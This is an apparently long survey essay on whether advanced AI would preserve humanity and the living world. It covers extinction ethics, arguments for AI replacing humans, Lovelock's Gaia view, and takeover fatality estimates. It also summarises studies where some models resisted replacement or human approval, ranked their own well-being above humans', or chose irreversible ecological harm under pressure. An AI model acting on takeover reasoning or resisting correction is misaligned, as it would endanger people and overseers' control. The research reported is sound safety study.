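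### Three views of extinction

Philosophers disagree about whether the end of humanity would be bad in itself. Émile Torres, who studies the ethics of human extinction, sorts their views into three groups. Nearly everyone in all three agrees that it would be bad if people suffered or died early.

On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the harm involved in dying out. Further-loss views also count the loss of everything that would have come afterwards. Derek Parfit held that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing all of it is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%. Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another 10 million years. Pro-extinctionists think a world without humans would be better than one with them, usually because of human suffering or the damage people do to other species.

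| View | A machine kills everyone | A machine honestly persuades everyone to have no children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Very bad, because people suffer and die early | Not bad, if nobody suffers as a result |
| Further-loss | Very bad, and the lost future may be the worst part | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | The killing is very bad, but the world is better afterwards | Good |

Most pro-extinctionists reject killing. David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by not having children. One exception is the Gaia Liberation Front, a group that has called for somebody to wipe out humanity with engineered diseases for the sake of the planet. Its position is close to the one Musk fears, but very unusual even among pro-extinctionists.

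The wide agreement about killing is only partly reassuring, because an agent may think that killing is very bad and still do it for something it considers much better. Some writers estimate that at least 10⁵⁸ digital people could live in the accessible universe. If a machine judged outcomes only by total well-being and expected to create that many happy lives, eight billion early deaths would hardly affect the total.

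Whether a machine with a further-loss view would protect humanity depends on what it thinks would be lost through extinction. If it thinks the loss would be happiness, other beings could supply that instead. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and by that definition humanity could survive even if a superintelligence replaced every human being. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that what people ought to do about extinction often depends on what they mean by the word, which in turn depends on what they value about humans.

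### Making way for better lives

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argued that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can build artificial beings with much better lives. He assumes that artificial minds could have every trait that matters morally, including consciousness, love and a sense of beauty, and that people could fairly easily leave out human faults such as cruelty and age-related decline.

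Shiller's main moral premise is that people should greatly improve the lives of future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those generations are. He defends it by comparing it to climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for their own gain, even if the people who later suffered would never have been born otherwise. Shiller sees no good grounds for accepting a duty not to make the future worse while denying a similar reason to make it better.

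He rules out force and suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He also says people may have a right to keep having children.

One objection is that people could use medicine to improve themselves instead. Shiller replies that it would probably be easier to design good lives from scratch, and that human bodies need a lot of food and space. To use invented figures, if the land that supports one person with a well-being of 60 could support ten artificial beings with a well-being of 90 each, the totals would be 60 and 900. Raising the person's well-being to 90 would still leave the human total at a tenth of the artificial one. Much of the argument therefore rests on how efficiently artificial beings would use resources.

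A critic might say that replacement isn't required because artificial beings who never exist cannot complain. But Shiller could answer that this reasoning would also excuse people who ruined the climate, since later generations would not otherwise have existed.

A better reply is that good lives may not be all that matters. *On the survival of humanity* (2017) contrasts two reasons for humanity to continue. One is to maximise the number of happy lives, which Shiller's artificial beings might do better. The other is that humanity has final value, so we should try to sustain it. Parents who love their daughter do not want to exchange her for a happier child. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last.

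Shiller thinks that attachment to one's own species is a bias like favouring one's own race or sex. He adds that if the human species is worth preserving, a token number of people in small communities would be enough. That might satisfy someone who only wants to conserve the species, but not someone who values what large numbers of people do together, such as keeping up thousands of languages or running a football league. Shiller has given a reason to create good artificial lives, but he has not shown that it outweighs everything people would lose by disappearing.

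Uncertainty about whether artificial minds would be conscious is also a practical reason to refuse. Shiller concedes that it is very reasonable to doubt whether people could ever know this. If humanity died out and its successors were not conscious, nobody would be left to enjoy the better world or to correct the mistake.

Conklin, in *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Shiller's. She considers AI systems whose interests would exceed those of humans in quality or quantity, and argues on anti-natalist grounds that people have a duty not to create them. One of her reasons is the danger they would pose to humanity and to their own survival.

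Shiller suggests in a footnote that replacing all animal life on Earth would be about as plausible as replacing humanity, because wild animals lead "desperate and uncertain lives". Elsewhere he suggests returning much of the planet to nature. The two proposals conflict, and a machine that cared only about well-being would have little reason to prefer the second.

Some people outside philosophy now hope that AI will replace humanity. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article from May 2026, describes an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take over from them. Its supporters believe that AIs could become morally superior to humans. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), such ideas have gained momentum, although some advocates explicitly oppose harming people. *Natural Selection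 Favors AIs over Humans* argues that even those who hope to fill the universe with digital minds have no reason to rush, because they might lose a few galaxies for each year of delay but could lose everything through a serious mistake.

### Moral and human-compatible

"Moral" and "human-compatible" are therefore different properties. Someone who claims that all superintelligences would converge on good values has to show both that they would be moral and that morality requires preserving humanity. If Petersen's 30% estimate that they would be moral is right, and there is an 80% chance (an invented figure) that morality requires preserving humanity, the chance of both is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. A superintelligence might also spare people for other reasons, but those would need their own arguments.

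Rights are the most promising link between moral goodness and humanity's survival. If morality forbids killing, deceiving or coercing people, it protects them even if they are inefficient at producing happiness. But these rights do not forbid honest persuasion, which might be all that Metzinger's machine would need to bring humanity to an end.

Even traits that people admire in one another could be dangerous in a superintelligence. In *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained language models to follow one of three sets of principles. One described a virtuous agent in Aristotle's sense, another described an agent subordinate to humans, and the third asked for general helpfulness and harmlessness. They then asked the models whether they agreed with 779 statements on topics such as gaining power and accepting human oversight.

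The virtuous models gave significantly more answers that would be worrying in a superintelligence. Yet they were as good as the generally harmless models at refusing requests for help with weapons, harassment and other crimes. The subordinate models gave the fewest worrying answers about power but were the most willing to help with harmful requests. In simulated workplaces, the virtuous models also did more than the subordinate ones to resist decisions such as replacing them or requiring human approval for their actions.

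The researchers instructed the virtuous models to value autonomy and self-worth, so part of the result follows from those principles. Del Pinal and colleagues also say they did not measure the models' ultimate goals. A virtuous superintelligence might well let people flourish, but people would no longer fully control that decision.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) recommends leaving most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change as they reflect, once people have aligned and tested them well. Anyone who adopts this proposal will first have to answer Gloor's question of whether such an AI may conclude that humanity should end.

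A machine could also be human-compatible without being very moral. It could keep people safe forever while helping them continue killing animals for food on today's scale. Someone who cares as much about animals as about people could agree that the machine is safe for humans and still think it is doing something terrible. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen discusses the suggestion that human extinction might be morally desirable because of how people treat animals, and notes that they may treat digital minds just as badly.

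## Would an advanced AI need the living world or destroy it?

An AI that needed people would give them less reason to worry about its values. The British scientist James Lovelock expected that AI would need people. He proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things, oceans, air and rocks form a single system that keeps the Earth fit for life. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he predicted that AI would give rise to "cyborgs", by which he meant self-sufficient electronic beings, not humans with mechanical parts. He thought they would become far more intelligent than people and still live peacefully beside them.

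His argument, which Penguin Random House's summary of *Novacene* gives in outline, has four steps:

1. Electronic life needs a cool planet as much as organic life does.
2. Organic life keeps the planet cool.
3. The machines will therefore preserve organic life.
4. People help to regulate the planet, so the machines will preserve them too.

Lovelock wrote that "Gaia will keep the peace" in Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an article adapted from the book. The machines would look after the living world because they had a use for it, like the fish farmer with his pond, so the peace would not depend on their being kind.

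The first step is partly right. Powell reports in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* that Lovelock thought neither people nor cyborgs could tolerate more than about 50 °C. Computer chips often run hotter than that, but they have to lose their heat to something cooler. But the long-term danger Lovelock had in mind was the slow brightening of the Sun. He told BBC Science Focus, in *James Lovelock*, that this would become too much for life in several hundred million years. A machine planning for the next thousand years could ignore that danger.

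Plants and plankton help cool the planet by taking carbon dioxide out of the air. But the machines would have to preserve organic life for this purpose only if they had no easier way to stay cool, and Lovelock himself thought they might cover large areas with mirrors to reflect sunlight. They also wouldn't need the oxygen that plants produce, which rusts iron.

The last step is the weakest. Plants and microbes cool the planet, while people are currently warming it. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that the human contribution is "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". But he expected the machines to be thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people, so intelligence is the contribution they would need least. A machine that needed a cool planet for its own purposes might even see people as a nuisance. Lovelock's premises would then provide the self-interested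 motive that Istvan only hints at in his essay. The motive would be weak for a very capable machine, because if it could remove carbon dioxide quickly, it would gain little from ending human emissions.

Lovelock did not expect the partnership to last. He wrote that the machines would need organic life "initially at least", and he hoped that people could enjoy a "peaceful retirement" during the first stage of the change. He thought cyborg scientists might exhibit live humans as Kew Gardens exhibits plants. Later the cyborgs might replace green plants with silicon ones that generate electricity, and the oxygen in the air would fall. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," he wrote. He imagined that the cyborgs would grieve for people no more than people grieve for their ancestor species.

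### Partners that stop needing each other

The hope is much older than Lovelock. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, quote the novelist Samuel Butler, who suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people as people depend on "the lower animals". But dependence does not guarantee kind treatment. People keep billions of chickens because they depend on them, and most of those chickens live for a few weeks in crowded sheds.

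Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species a mutualism. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among gelada monkeys and leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because the wolves catch more rodents there. The wolves are stronger, but they would lose this advantage if they attacked the monkeys. Today's AI systems have similar reasons to get along with people. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence*, a 2026 paper, lists what these systems depend on humans for, including data, energy, maintenance and legal permission to operate. It also warns that mutualisms are rarely stable by default.

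*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models what happens as an AI comes to depend less on people. People and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI cares only about its own output. Suppose AI technology makes resources ten times as productive for people, so that they need only 10% of the stock to live as well as before AI. Suppose also that the workers and infrastructure the AI relies on need 20%. The AI can give people that 20% and work at full productivity, or take everything and work less productively without them.

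- If it would be half as productive alone, taking everything yields 0.5 and sharing yields 0.8, so it shares.
- If it would be 90% as productive alone, taking everything yields 0.9, so sharing no longer pays.

Making the AI a thousand times more capable multiplies all these numbers by a thousand and leaves the choice unchanged. The choice depends on how well the AI could manage alone, though Mohseni assumes that this improves with capability. People could still keep their standard of living under an independent AI if they could do it enough damage, which in this example means being able to destroy more than 10% of its output. Forests cannot threaten anyone, so if they were no longer useful, their survival would depend on somebody caring about them.

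Very unequal partners sometimes stay together for a long time. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria, but most of their genes have moved to the cell's nucleus. Mohseni notes that this put the host in control. Domestication likewise gives people great influence over how cattle breed. When tractors and cars replaced working horses, the number of horses fell steeply, and people keep many of the remaining ones because they enjoy riding them. An AI that had no more use for people might similarly keep some out of affection or curiosity, but mutualism does not supply those motives.

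Lo and Zhao's model suggests that natural selection could work against AIs that help people, even while the machines still needed the living world. In the model, AI lineages, which are families of systems that share the same technology, compete with one another. Helping people uses a lineage's resources, so if all the lineages share the benefits, those that don't help will spread faster. Selection favours helping only if people direct their support to the lineages that helped them, for example by restoring those first after a failure, and only while the lineages cannot easily restore themselves.

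A cool climate is a shared benefit of this kind. A machine that cleared a forest for a data centre would get all of the land but suffer only a small part of the warming. If thousands of machines reasoned this way, they could destroy a biosphere they all needed. People know that they depend on nature, as documented in the IPBES report, yet they have damaged it badly. Lovelock's third step therefore needs either a single machine in control or machines that can make and enforce agreements.

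### Would nature recover after humans?

*If we go extinct due to misaligned AI* (plex, 2024) argues that we should not expect nature to recover if a misaligned superintelligence destroys humanity. After a different catastrophe, nature would recover, and many people find some consolation in that thought. Forest has already spread around Chernobyl, and over millions of years new species would replace the lost ones. The text comes from AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, and plex posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum.

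A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave nobody to compete with the forests, but a superintelligence that killed everyone would still be there. For almost any goal, it would want matter and energy, including the sunlight that plants live on. People have already taken over much of the biosphere in this way, and plex expects an AI to do it faster and more thoroughly. An AI with an unlimited goal might even dismantle the planet to use the rock and metal inside it, about 12 million tonnes for each square metre of the surface.

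The claim is conditional, as plex told commenters who thought that an AI might spare people. It concerns what would happen to nature if an AI had already wiped out humanity. In that case plex put the chance that nature would survive below 0.1%. One commenter put it at around 1%, partly out of doubt about their own reasoning, and gave these grounds:

- Many people value conservation, and a somewhat misaligned AI might inherit some of that concern, especially as conservation could be a fairly simple goal to learn.
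- Leaving one planet alone would cost such an AI a tiny fraction of what it could expect to own.
- An AI might be unable to seize power reliably without killing everyone, yet have no need to destroy nature, which poses much less of a threat to it.

The last reason answers the objection that an AI with any concern for living things would also have spared people. The same commenter thought nature's chances were much better, in the tens of per cent, if most people died but the AI kept a small number alive. Another commenter suggested that someone else, such as aliens the AI met later, might pay it to preserve people or nature.

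Both figures are guesses, and "nature" is a vague word. Microbes live kilometres underground and could survive the loss of every forest, but not the dismantling of the planet. The estimate of below 0.1% also assumes that the AI wants more or less unlimited resources. An AI that could achieve its goal on one site might kill people to protect itself and leave life elsewhere alone.

The popular story of an AI that removes people to save the planet belongs to the same small set of exceptions. The AI's makers would have to give it a lasting concern for nature but fail to give it one for people.

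### How much heat could the Earth take?

An AI could also destroy the living world by using a lot of energy, even if it didn't want the world's land or atoms. Almost all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. People use about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), which is 0.04 watts per square metre (W/m²) when spread over the Earth's 510 trillion square metres. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) compares this with the 2.7 W/m² from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. Waste heat therefore hardly matters to the global climate today.

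A hundred times as much energy would release about 4 W/m², roughly the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. At 30% growth a year, energy use would reach that level in ln(100) ÷ ln(1.3) ≈ 17.6 years. Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming with a simple formula:

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q ÷ ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1]

Here Q is the waste heat in W/m², T₀ is the Earth's present average temperature (288 kelvin, or about 15 °C), S is the strength of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 W/m²) and A is the share of sunlight that the Earth reflects (0.3). The table shows the formula's results for larger and larger economies. Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the start of the industrial era.

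| Energy use compared with today | Waste heat (W/m²) | Warming (°C) | Years at 2% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4 | 1.2 | 233 | 18 |
| 500 times | 20 | 5.9 | 314 | 24 |
| 1,000 times | 40 | 11.4 | 349 | 26 |
| 3,500 times | 140 | 35 | 412 | 31 |

Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of about 6 °C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that 12 °C could make large areas uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. Warming of 35 °C would bring the average temperature to 50 °C, Lovelock's limit for machines. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would rise from the level that causes 6 °C of warming to the level that causes 35 °C in about seven years. Machines that stopped expanding only when the heat began to threaten them would therefore stop too late to save most other species.

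Nobody knows whether an economy could grow at 30% a year. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an online series about the physical limits to growth. The series estimates that an economy run by robots and powered by today's kind of solar panels could grow by at most about 60% a year. With thin, short-lived panels, it estimates that the energy supply alone might double within weeks. These are upper limits on what production could achieve, so they make 30% growth conceivable without making it likely.

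The table leaves out several things that would change the result. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the eventual warming from 4 W/m² would probably be nearer 3 °C than 1.2 °C. But the oceans take decades or longer to warm, so temperatures would lag well behind such rapid growth. Machines could also shade the planet, slow their expansion or move their industry into space, where waste heat would not harm the Earth.

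The amount of heat added also depends on the energy source. Nuclear power releases heat that would otherwise have stayed in its fuel, while solar panels add heat only by absorbing sunlight that the Earth would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, perfectly black and efficient panels would add 0.3 units of heat for each unit of power. Black panels that turned only 25% of the light into electricity would add 0.3 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2 units, so real panels might have little or no advantage over nuclear power.

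A solar-powered economy would run out of land before it overheated the planet. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that panels covering all the land on Earth would supply about 6,000 terawatts, or 300 times what people use now. Even a hundredfold increase in energy use would need a third of the land. Panels could replace most forests and farms while the waste heat was still fairly modest.

### The price of leaving the Earth alone

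The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that could collect all the rest would lose less than a billionth of its energy by leaving the Earth in sunshine. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach.

Even if sparing the living world meant giving up very little, an AI would still need a reason to do it. A machine that cared only about paperclips would take the last billionth as well, to make a few more paperclips, but one that valued the living world even slightly might leave it alone. Modest concern for people made almost no difference to the machine that could make 10 billion paperclips by seizing the Earth, because that machine needed the Earth to reach the other planets. Concern for nature is therefore least likely to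 restrain an AI early on, while the Earth is still nearly everything it has.

Redwood Research thinks it about 85% likely that an AI that took over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from its own preferences or through trade. It puts the chance that such a motive would exist and be strong enough at about 70%. One reader of the post thought there was no more than a 10–15% chance that the AI would care even a little. These numbers concern industrial expansion alone. Including deaths during the takeover itself, Redwood Research estimates that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all people on average.

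Nature might do worse than people in such a future. Redwood Research points out that preserving the Earth would take more resources than keeping humans alive, so an AI with very little concern for people might put them in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. The odds that plex and the commenter gave do not cover this case, because they apply only if everyone is dead. If the AI also cared about what people wanted, it would have a reason to save the forests, since most people would hate to lose them.

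Sparing the Earth could be harder for an AI that needs to expand quickly. Redwood Research expects that keeping people alive would delay an AI's expansion by less than a year and probably by less than a month. That delay would matter little to a patient AI, but several AIs racing one another for control of space might be unable to accept it. One reader, replying to the online post *But why would the AI kill us?*, guesses that killing people would gain an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources, but adds that developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people incidentally. Racing AIs might each prefer a living Earth and still help to destroy it unless they could agree to slow down.

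## What do current models value when people, animals and the environment compete?

An AI would need to care a little about the living world to spare it, even if doing so took almost no resources. Nobody can test a superintelligence for such concern, but researchers have asked current language models about pollution, animals and human lives. In a few experiments, they have also checked whether the models' actions match their answers.

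### Green answers to a German survey

The German environment ministry and its agency have surveyed adults' environmental attitudes every two years since 1996. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) put 17 statements from the survey to 31 language models. Seven statements measure concern, such as worry or anger about environmental damage, and ten measure understanding, meaning how someone thinks about environmental problems rather than how many facts they know. Each set gives a score from 0 to 10.

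Nineteen of the models scored above the 2024 German average on both concern and understanding, and only four scored below it on both. The gap was modest, since 22 models were within one standard deviation of the average, a range that includes about two-thirds of Germans. Neither a model's size nor its country of origin made a systematic difference to how green it was.

A high score is not a sign of hostility to people. One of the statements a model can agree with is that environmental protection brings "a greater quality of life and better health for everyone". Another expresses worry about the environment that future generations will inherit, which someone who wanted humanity to die out would be unlikely to share. The models also gave ordinary practical advice on heating, electricity, travel and food. Following it would cut a person's emissions by up to about five tonnes of carbon dioxide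 a year. But agreeing that everyone should accept a lower standard of living doesn't show how a model would choose between a village and a forest, so a model that was hostile to people could probably score well too.

The answers also depended on who seemed to be asking. Kunkel and colleagues told three of the models that the user had a particular job, such as finance chief or environmental campaigner. Claude Sonnet 4.6 moved an average of 1.9 points from its usual position on the two scales, and GPT-5.2 moved 0.7. That is a lot when scores mostly lie between 6 and 10. Answers about money were even less stable. When the researchers asked how much to invest in preserving ecosystems, the same model's answer could change by orders of magnitude depending on whether they asked for a figure in billions or trillions.

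### Who gets the last place in the boat?

The German survey covers little about animals as individuals. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on speciesism, discrimination against a being because of its species. They used a language model to write 1,003 remarks, such as praise for a pair of boots made from buffalo hide, and checked them by hand. The models recognised 86% of the remarks as speciesist but judged only 34% morally wrong.

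The models' disapproval followed Western custom, as they condemned 49% of the remarks about fur but only 28% of those about meat. More capable models did not consistently condemn more of the remarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged 30% of them wrong, while the later Claude Sonnet 4 judged 21% wrong.

Jotautaitė and colleagues then gave seven models dilemmas that psychologists had already used with people. In one set, two boats are sinking and the model can save only one. The models nearly always saved a single human, even when the other boat held 100 dogs or 100 pigs. American adults also favoured humans, but less strongly, and the preference was much weaker in children aged five to nine.

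In another set, a human and a chimpanzee have the same deadly disease and there is medicine for only one. The researchers varied the mental capacity of each and stated that both could suffer equally.

| Patients | American adults favoured | Models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee of equal capacity | The human | Neither |
| More capable human, less capable chimpanzee | The human | The human (six of seven models) |
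| Less capable human, more capable chimpanzee | The human | The chimpanzee (five of seven models; the other two favoured neither) |

The models also strongly favoured the more capable patient when both were human, whereas people had only a weak preference.

### What if people are the less capable ones?

Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models weigh mental capacity more heavily than species. This might also explain the boat results, if the models assume that humans have greater mental capacity than dogs.

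A model might save one human instead of 100 dogs because humans are more capable. That explanation is uncomfortable, because people would not be the most capable beings in a world with a superintelligence. A system with the same priorities, and as far above humans in capability as humans are above dogs, might save one machine like itself instead of 100 people.

That conclusion needs several further assumptions. The system would have to keep these priorities as it became more capable, and it would have to treat a machine's survival as mattering in the way a patient's does. The priorities would also have to reflect more than the wording of the questions. The medicine dilemmas emphasise capacity, and the models may have relied on it only for that reason. Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether an irrelevant trait would have had the same effect if emphasised instead. The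 boat results have other possible explanations, such as a human's longer life expectancy or duties to people who depend on that human.

Even if a model really did prefer more capable beings, that preference would only affect which of two beings it saved when it couldn't save both. A doctor who gives the last dose to one patient isn't necessarily willing to kill the other. The preference also wouldn't give the model a reason to remove people for the sake of nature. A forest has no mental capacity, so a system that ranked things by capacity alone would rank people above forests.

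### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Dilemmas about boats and medicine cover only a few choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's choices were consistent across hundreds of subjects. They wrote 500 outcomes, including the gift of a kayak, a fall in global poverty and the discovery of a new species in the Amazon. They then showed 23 models pairs of outcomes, in both orders, and made them pick "A" or "B".

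Next they looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. It gives each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for the fact that a model does not always answer the same way. The chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ turns the number in brackets into a probability, using the bell curve. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the number in brackets is 1 and the model should pick *x* about 84% of the time.

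The larger a model was, the better a function of this kind predicted its choices. Larger models were also less likely to choose in circles, for example by preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. The largest models did this with fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes. When the researchers asked open questions instead, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. In these respects, larger models look more like the steelworks planner, which always pursues the same goal.

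The models' utilities also became more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train large models on much of the same text.

Some of the values were ones that no developer is likely to have intended. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own well-being mattered more than that of a middle-class American. The researchers worked out such exchange rates by fitting a curve to the utility of saving *N* lives:

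U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose *a* is 1 for both countries, and *b* is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. Saving one Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3. Saving *N* American lives has the same utility when ln(N) = 2.3, which makes *N* about 10.

The curve fits GPT-4o's answers closely, but it would be a strange basis for real decisions. On this curve, saving ten lives instead of one is as great an improvement as saving a billion instead of 100 million, because both multiply the number by ten. It probably describes how the model answers quick questions about numbers better than it describes any plan the model would carry out.

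Forced choices also make a model pick something when it has no preference. Some models always picked "A", whichever outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues averaged each model's choices over both orders of the options, so always picking "A" counted as indifference. Their utility functions then predicted the models' other choices much better.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found less consistency when they asked models to estimate how much a particular person would pay for things. Someone who would pay £30 for a tent and £20 for a stove should pay £10 to swap the stove for the tent, but the models' estimates were not consistent in this way. These estimates concerned somebody else's preferences, so they don't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues. But they suggest that a consistent ranking of outcomes can hide inconsistency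 about how much better one outcome is than another.

### From answers to actions

The models in these experiments did not have to act on their choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) therefore made 20 models perform whichever of two tasks they picked. More capable models were again more consistent, at least when choosing which questions to answer. But some models strongly tended to pick the first option, and others the second. Without those models the trend was weaker, and for workplace tasks it was too weak to distinguish from chance.

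The models also agreed with each other less as the tasks became more practical. The typical correlation between two models' preferences, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.79 for types of question and between 0.5 and 0.6 for types of workplace task. All 20 models tended to avoid questions that asked for an ethical judgement, which makes it harder to learn their values by asking.

A model's answers to a values questionnaire are a poor guide even to its answers to other questions. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard values questionnaire, then asked them to choose what to do in 3,000 situations from Reddit posts. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.32, so the questionnaire accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the models' choices. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41.

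In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first repeated the forced choices with seven models, using outcomes such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a particular country. The rankings were very consistent, and the fitted utilities predicted about 94% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports and translations for a competition. In one version, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model ranked highly if the model won, and in the other, an outcome it ranked low.

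Judges who did not know which work was done for the favoured outcome preferred it 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the researchers simply told the models how important it was to do well, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models were capable of better work. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve their work compared with a competition with nothing at stake.

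This is good evidence that a model can rank outcomes without being motivated by that ranking, though it covers only one way a motive could affect behavior. A well-trained assistant should perhaps write equally good essays no matter who benefits. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' advice about donations did match the models' preferences.

Animal welfare had little influence on the holidays that models booked. Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, had ten models act as travel agents for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. For example, a customer might ask for an authentic spectacle in Seville, where the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Booking at random would have avoided harm to animals 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7% of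 the time, and the worst two avoided it 19% of the time.

The researchers deliberately made the harmful option the closest match to each request, so a low score may result as much from trying to satisfy the customer as from disregarding animals. When the models were told that they worked for a company that cared about "the people, animals, and places" a trip affects, their scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. The models could evidently identify the trips that harmed animals, but most avoided them only when the prompt suggested that their employer wanted this.

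### Ecological choices under pressure

An employer can also push the other way. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) gave models practical decisions in which at least one option would bring a short-term gain but do irreversible harm, for example to living systems. They posed the same decisions at six levels of pressure. The lowest level used neutral instructions. At higher levels, they told the model that only one performance measure mattered, threatened to decommission it or told it to ignore side effects.

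The table shows how often Qwen3-30B, an openly available Chinese model, chose irreversible harm in the 22 decisions where such harm was an option. It also shows the results for three versions that the researchers trained further on documents favouring outcomes good for people, the biosphere and the AI itself.

| Pressure | Original model | Light extra training | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
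| Neutral | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Performance target | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Target is the only measure | 9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threat to decommission | 14% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Ignore side effects | 64% | 0% | 5% | 23% |
| Maximum | 77% | 5% | 18% | 32% |

The original model looks entirely green until the pressure becomes strong. The extra training helped a great deal, but surprisingly, the lightest version helped most. Northen and Wang suspect that heavy training made the model more fragile, but they have no firm explanation.

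They summarise each column by averaging the six rates, with the first and last counting half. For the original model this gives

(0 ÷ 2 + 0 + 9 + 14 + 64 + 77 ÷ 2) ÷ 5 ≈ 25%.

A prompt that told the original model to talk warmly about sustainability but base its decisions on business figures raised its average to 97%. The same prompt raised the lightly trained version's average from 0.4% to only 7%. A model can therefore easily produce kind words about nature, but training can make its choices much harder to shift with a prompt.

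Northen and Wang also tested 21 models from various developers, using a somewhat different method. The averages ranged from 0% to 93%, and most of the models expressed concern but gave in under pressure. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 never chose irreversible harm. However, Claude models had helped to write the scenarios, which may have favoured models from the same family, and a score of zero could reflect either firm values or a test that was too easy. The scores are also rough, because each comes from a single run. Updating only the software that ran the original Qwen model lowered its average from 25% to about 20%.

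The models that failed this test sacrificed nature to meet a business target, which is the opposite of what Istvan expects from AGI. The test is much weaker evidence of what they would do if nature and people were in direct conflict. Northen and Wang wrote 64 scenarios in which an option that helps people, the biosphere or the AI harms one of the others. They report how often two of the trained versions chose irreversible harm in these scenarios, but not yet which of the three the models sacrificed.

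### Shared values or shared training?

Large models are becoming more similar in their values, which might seem to count against the orthogonality thesis. If more capable systems keep arriving at the same values, perhaps intelligence alone leads to them.

Shared training is a simpler explanation for the models' agreement than a moral truth that every intelligent being discovers. Huang and colleagues found that American and Chinese models made almost identical choices in the 3,000 situations, with correlations of at least 0.99. The models' average choices also correlated at 0.99 with the average choices of 47 Americans, who differed widely among themselves. A system that learns from an enormous amount of human writing could easily end up near the human average, but there is no particular reason why a universal moral truth would match that average.

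The results about animals are similar. If harming animals for trivial reasons is wrong, and more intelligent systems are better at discovering moral truths, more capable models should condemn such harm more often. Jotautaitė and colleagues found no such trend. This is only weak evidence against the moral-discovery argument, because developers train models to give answers that customers will accept, and most customers eat meat.

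Stronger evidence for orthogonality comes from changing a model's values directly. All four versions of Qwen3-30B answered 42 of 50 questions correctly on the same test of general knowledge, but under maximum pressure they chose irreversible harm from 5% to 77% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%. As with emergent misalignment, people changed what a model chose without making it noticeably more or less capable. These models are far from superintelligent, so the results cannot show that values would be as easy to change in a much more capable system.

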